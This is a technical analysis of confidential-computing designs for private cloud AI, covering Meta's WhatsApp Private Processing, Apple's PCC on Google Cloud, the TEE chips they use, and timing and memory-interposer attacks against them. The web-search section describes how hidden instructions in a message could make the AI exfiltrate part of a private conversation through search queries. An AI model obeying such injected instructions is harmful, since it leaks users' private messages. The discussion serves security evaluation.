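Another finding was that an engineer could use geography to help identify who sent a request. Meta has about 100 edge locations, where traffic enters its network, and a phone usually uses the nearest one both to get a token and to send requests. An engineer could direct all of a region's traffic to one data center, reduce the number of servers there, and compare when phones fetched tokens with when requests arrived. The engineer could also send the targeted person messages likely to prompt a request, and check whether one arrived.

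Hess and colleagues rated this finding informational. They advised Meta to divide the necessary permissions among different employees and to vary how long tokens last. The finding was unresolved in August 2025. Meta replied that it intended to weaken the link between fetching a token and first using it, and that such attacks would become difficult as more people used the service. Meta's 2026 white paper mentions limits on what phones log but no change to token timing.

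NCC Group found a similar weakness at Google. A phone goes through four steps to connect, and each step narrows down when its request could arrive. If only one person were using the service then, Google could tell whose request it was. People with unusual habits, such as regularly uploading large documents, would also be easier to recognize. Encryption does not hide these patterns, because neither system disguised the length of the model's replies when the reviewers examined it.

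NCC Group rated the exploitability as low and the overall risk as medium, but considered timing attacks the system's most prominent privacy risk, partly because a lone insider might carry one out unnoticed. Google called the risk theoretical and said that having many simultaneous users makes individual requests hard to match. That defense is reasonable at busy times but weaker when traffic is light or a person's requests are unusual. NCC Group understood that Google was also developing a fix.

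### When WhatsApp connects directly

For some features, the phone now uses the relay only while Meta's system chooses a server, then connects to that server directly through Meta's network. Meta may then see the user's internet address, though it still cannot read the request. The white paper does not name these features, but it does describe support for live audio and video, where sending data through another company would add delay.

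As substitutes, Meta chooses later connections at random, sets a minimum number of servers to choose from and strictly limits retries. Suppose an attacker controls one of n servers and can make the system choose t times. The chance of reaching the compromised server at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With three attempts, the chance is about 0.3% if there are 1,000 servers and 87.5% if there are two. The protection therefore depends heavily on the limits, which Meta does not publish.

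These measures make it harder to steer a known user to a compromised server, but they do not restore anonymity. Meta could still learn when a particular address was using an AI feature. Apple's 2024 design hides the address before a request reaches PCC, so Meta's version of non-targetability is now weaker for these features.

### Web search

When a question needs information that is not on the protected servers, such as today's news, the model writes a search query based on the user's prompt and relevant parts of the conversation. The query leaves the protected environment in plain text and goes to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company.

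Meta limits each web search query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. It does not attach the user's identity to queries, instructs the model to include as little information as possible in them, and lets users turn web search off. But 100 characters can hold a person's name, employer and diagnosis, so a query can identify someone without being linked to an account.

The limits also matter if someone sends the user a message with hidden instructions for the AI. Those instructions could in principle use web search to send out up to 500 characters of a private conversation in a single turn. The text would go to Meta and the search company, but not necessarily to whoever wrote the instructions. Meta gives such attacks as a reason for limiting the number of queries, yet it dismisses the danger in its threat model on the grounds that features built on Private Processing share no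 data with anyone else.

The protected servers can remain stateless during a search because they keep nothing after replying. But the service as a whole is neither confidential nor stateless in Apple's sense, because Meta can read the query and Meta's white paper sets no limit on how long Meta or the search company may keep it.

Apple Intelligence raises the same difficulty because it can also search the web for current information, according to Apple's privacy page. Apple's *Search & Privacy* notice states that some information goes to Apple without being associated with the user, and that users can let Apple store their searches without linking them to their identity. Apple and Meta therefore protect searches mainly by separating them from the user's identity, an older and weaker protection than keeping the text secret. WhatsApp shows users the exact query alongside the answer, after the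 query has left the protected servers.

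## The spread of confidential computing to AI services

Apple designed its own servers for PCC in 2024, but Meta bought the protected processors for Private Processing from AMD and NVIDIA. Any company can buy such chips, and several now offer or plan confidential AI services that use them. In June 2026 Apple also turned to other companies' chips for the part of PCC that runs in Google's data centers.

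### How standard chips protect a request

A cloud server normally runs several virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that divides the hardware among them and can read all their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), remove that access. The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts the data only inside the chip.

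A hostile hypervisor could rearrange encrypted memory or restore its old contents without decrypting it. AMD's processor therefore records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and blocks such changes. According to Meta, the main attack left to the hypervisor is to stop the virtual machine from running. A host could report a false time to make expired software look current, so Meta's virtual machines get the time from an authenticated source when they start and then rely on a processor counter that the host cannot influence.

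Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), which need their own protection. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware and produces its own attestation. Once the virtual machine has verified that attestation, it sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU, so the host carries only encrypted data between them. The GPU also disables the debugging ports and performance counters that a host could use to observe its computations.

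Meta lists two gaps in the Hopper generation. The GPU's own memory is unencrypted, so an attacker who could tap it, or read it just after a shutdown, might recover user data. Meta considers such attacks difficult because the memory sits in the same package as the processor, runs very fast and locks during events such as resets.

The other gap is NVLink, the connection between GPUs. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 200 gigabytes, while an H100 typically has 80, so the model must be split across at least three GPUs. These GPUs exchange intermediate results computed from the user's text, and on Hopper the results cross NVLink unencrypted. To protect them, Meta relies partly on the link's speed and on the lack of commercial tapping equipment. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink. Meta's October 2026 white paper still describes Hopper hardware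 and does not say whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory.

### PCC on Google Cloud

Apple announced on June 8, 2026, that it would run some PCC workloads on Google Cloud. It had built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini family, and it wanted NVIDIA GPUs for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools. PCC continues to run on Apple's own chips.

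The Google servers combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe Titan's job as protecting the integrity of the hardware and of the startup process. Apple then adds protections that an ordinary confidential virtual machine lacks:

- **Host software.** Apple treats everything from the firmware to the host's operating system as software that outsiders must be able to inspect, and built an open-source version of the host software with Google. Meta instead monitors its hosts for signs of tampering, such as unexpected logins or new devices.
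- **Two roots of trust.** If a compromised component could leak user data, its software attestation must rest on chips from at least two independent vendors. A stolen Intel key, for example, would not be enough to forge it.
- **A hardware ledger.** Apple records all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC in an append-only ledger, much like its software log. This makes it harder to slip in a rigged machine.
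- **Separation inside the server.** A separate process first reads the incoming data of each request, the shared model software restarts frequently, and a different virtual machine holds the attested keys. An attacker who takes over one of these parts does not automatically control the others.

Apple also keeps control of the software. Its devices accept only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google cannot substitute its own version.

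Apple's expansion to Google Cloud transfers some trust to Google, although Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) concludes that it does not. Google runs the buildings and makes Titan, so where Titan is one of only two roots of trust, a user worried about Google has to rely on the vendor of the other. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. If the design works, an order to hand over users' requests would produce only ciphertext. An order to tamper with the servers would be more dangerous, because Google's staff have physical access to them.

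### Was Apple first?

Apple claimed that until its announcement nobody had combined the available parts into a "comprehensive, end-to-end" system for confidential AI that could work worldwide. Meta's system is a counterexample, since by 2025 it already combined confidential virtual machines and GPUs with attestation that phones check, an outside log, a relay and anonymous tokens. Meta engineers spoke about it at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco in June 2026, and Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) call it "one of the first large-scale applications of confidential computing" in the summary of their talk.

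Whether Apple's claim holds therefore depends on the word "comprehensive". Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave a stricter meaning to such terms in a keynote at the same summit. As Converge Digest reports, Krstić divided cloud AI into four levels:

| Level | What protects the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mainly the company's policies |
| 1 | A sealed, auditable environment with measured software and tamper-resistant logs |
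| 2 | Level 1, plus public verification, anonymous sign-in and non-targetability |
| 3 | Level 2, plus defenses against side channels and rigged hardware, with less trust in the cloud provider |

Private Processing broadly fits Level 2, though its direct connections weaken anonymity. It also has some Level 3 features, including a log of approved machines, but it leaves more of the defense against side channels to individual programs and does not let phones check the host's software. Apple can reasonably say that its design for Google Cloud is the first to aim at all of Level 3 on standard chips, but not that nobody had built a complete pipeline before. Apple's pipeline was unfinished when it made the claim, since it said the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

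### What has arrived

NVIDIA wrote in June that PCC was already running on its GPUs. In July, MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) relayed a report that Apple now asks for consent before some features, such as generating shapes in its office apps, send data to Google Cloud. The notice reportedly states that Google may not train on the data or keep it long-term. These restrictions would be unnecessary if Google could never read the data, so the notice may simply be meant to reassure people, or some of these features may have weaker protection than PCC.

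It is less clear whether the complete protections are running. Apple promised an updated security guide and details of its research program by the end of 2026, along with published software, testing tools and access to live servers for researchers in its bug bounty program. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' published terms, shows that Apple expanded the guide's front page on July 7. The new topics recorded include AI agents and home security video, but not Google Cloud. Apple changed the page again on August 14, and the tracker had found no further changes as of October 21. The guide's inner pages may contain more, but there is no clear public sign that the promised update or the access to live servers has arrived.

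One of the guide's July additions is an agent that holds a conversation over a lasting connection "with bounded cross-request state". This is looser than Apple's promise to keep nothing after each reply, because some information survives from one request to the next.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it prepares PCC servers, but this audit does not settle the matter either. The latest report on those controls (Apple, 2026) covers the year to April 30, 2026, which ended before the Google expansion was announced.

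### Why it matters which chip signs

An attestation shows that a genuine chip signed a statement, but not who owns the chip or where it is. Someone who buys a server with the right model of processor and extracts its signing key can sign a false report that any machine of their choice is running WhatsApp's approved software. A phone that trusts every genuine AMD chip would accept the report, provided that an insider could also direct the phone's traffic to the false server.

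Trail of Bits found in its 2025 review that Private Processing had this weakness because its attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines. Later that year, academic researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory, and showed that such attacks were cheaper than many engineers had assumed.

| Attack | Type of memory | Approximate cost | Result |
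|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | $50 | Read and changed data protected by Intel SGX, and made an altered AMD virtual machine pass attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and secrets from AMD virtual machines |

The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. In outline,

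C = E(K, a, P)

where P is the data, a is its address in memory, K is the secret key and C is the ciphertext. The formula contains no counter or random value, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker watching the memory can tell when a value repeats, and can match ciphertexts to known values until they reveal a key. An attacker who can also write to the memory can put back an old ciphertext, which the processor will decrypt as if it were current. Intel's early SGX chips used counters to prevent this, but that limited how much memory they could protect, and Intel dropped the counters from its larger server chips.

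Intel's design was especially exposed because its attestation keys pass through main memory, inside an enclave. AMD keeps its attestation key in a separate security processor, but researchers in Berlin extracted AMD attestation keys in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply. TEE.fail also showed that a forged processor attestation can undermine NVIDIA's protection. The user relies on the virtual machine to check the GPU, so a fake virtual machine can present a genuine GPU's attestation while running the model somewhere else.

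The chipmakers replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix for TEE.fail. But the industry's own definition of a TEE, from the Confidential Computing Consortium and adopted in Meta's white paper, includes protection from anyone "with physical access to the hardware".

Meta includes physical attacks in its threat model and relies on guarded data centers, encrypted memory and anonymous routing to limit them. But it rules defeating attestation out of scope, arguing that this would require collusion with a chipmaker. The attacks of 2021 and 2025 show that an attacker with a suitable chip may not need a chipmaker's help.

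Meta's log of authorized machines is a better defense against extracted keys. The company now records the certificates of individual AMD chips, so if a phone connects only to logged chips, an attacker can't use a key extracted from someone else's server. Apple's ledger does the same for Google Cloud and also covers the rest of the hardware. In both cases, an attacker must tamper with a machine already on the list or get a rigged one added.

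A list of machines cannot show whether anyone has opened one since it was added. Meta could log the certificate of a chip whose key it had extracted, and outsiders could not tell that entry from the others. Apple's two roots of trust help against a key stolen from a single vendor, but an intruder with physical access to an open server can reach both chips. The remaining protection is physical security, which Apple's 2024 practice of letting an outside observer watch its inspections addresses more directly than any log. Apple's June announcement does not mention such observers at Google's sites.

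Other flaws require no physical access. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google Cloud told customers to update and restart virtual machines on AMD's latest server processors. The flaws could leak data between programs inside the same virtual machine. This is less dangerous than a host reading everything, but it matters to a service that processes several people's requests on one machine.

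### Other services and projects

Meta's Private Processing began with message summaries and writing suggestions. It now also supports Incognito Chat, which lets people talk privately with Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp. People may tell an assistant things they would not write to a friend, so the protected servers now handle more sensitive text.

The Chinese phone maker OPPO uses Google Cloud's confidential computing for some AI features on its phones. It calls the service Private Computing Cloud, which has the same initials as Apple's system. OPPO credits Google as its partner and does not appear to acknowledge Apple, but the name suggests it knew of PCC.

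Google Cloud mostly sells the components and leaves customers to build the service. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists which products are ready and which are still in preview. Customers can already use H100 GPUs in Confidential Space, where several organizations can combine data without showing it to one another or to Google. They can also have Intel verify the attestation, an outside check that users of Private AI Compute lack. Confidential virtual machines with cheaper Blackwell GPUs were still in preview in June 2026.

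Google also released open-source software that encrypts a prompt on the user's device and decrypts it only inside an attested server. The software protects the content of a request but, as Lugani and Narjala describe it, does not hide who sent it. A developer who wanted non-targetability would therefore have to add a relay and anonymous tokens. Google mentions PCC as a customer's system that it helps to host, but does not name it as the model for these products.

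Google has since announced the TPU 8tx, an AI chip that Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page presents as a system for "secure and confidential inference". TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls it Google's first confidential TPU, though Private AI Compute already ran on TPUs with protections Google had built itself. The new system uses AMD processors as hosts. TechRadar suggests this is probably because Google's audited confidential software does not run on Axion, Google's own processor.

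Microsoft previewed confidential inferencing in September 2024, three months after Apple announced PCC, starting with a speech recognition model. The service used H100 GPUs and OHTTP. Microsoft presented it as part of Azure's confidential computing business, which dates from 2017, and does not appear to cite PCC as a template. Microsoft's wider use of confidential computing has less to do with AI. Converge Digest's *Inside the Confidential Computing Summit* (2026) lists sign-in tokens, software licensing and payments among the services that Microsoft has moved into protected environments. "Confidential tenancy", which would give customers cryptographic control over how their data moves, is still on Microsoft's roadmap.

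OpenPCC is the project most openly inspired by Apple's PCC. The company Confident Security released it in 2025 as open-source software that others can run on their own servers. In an announcement on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, its developers argue that a service must combine full encryption with full anonymity and store no prompts. OpenPCC is a published standard available to anyone, but that does not show that it is used on a large scale.

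In 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published research on confidential inference, describing a design in which data stays encrypted until it reaches a small, trusted program that passes it to the AI chip. The design is meant to protect users' data from exposure and also to protect the company's model from theft, which is not among Apple's five requirements. Anthropic did not present the design as a version of PCC, and publishing it did not give users of its Claude models a way to verify the servers that handle their requests.
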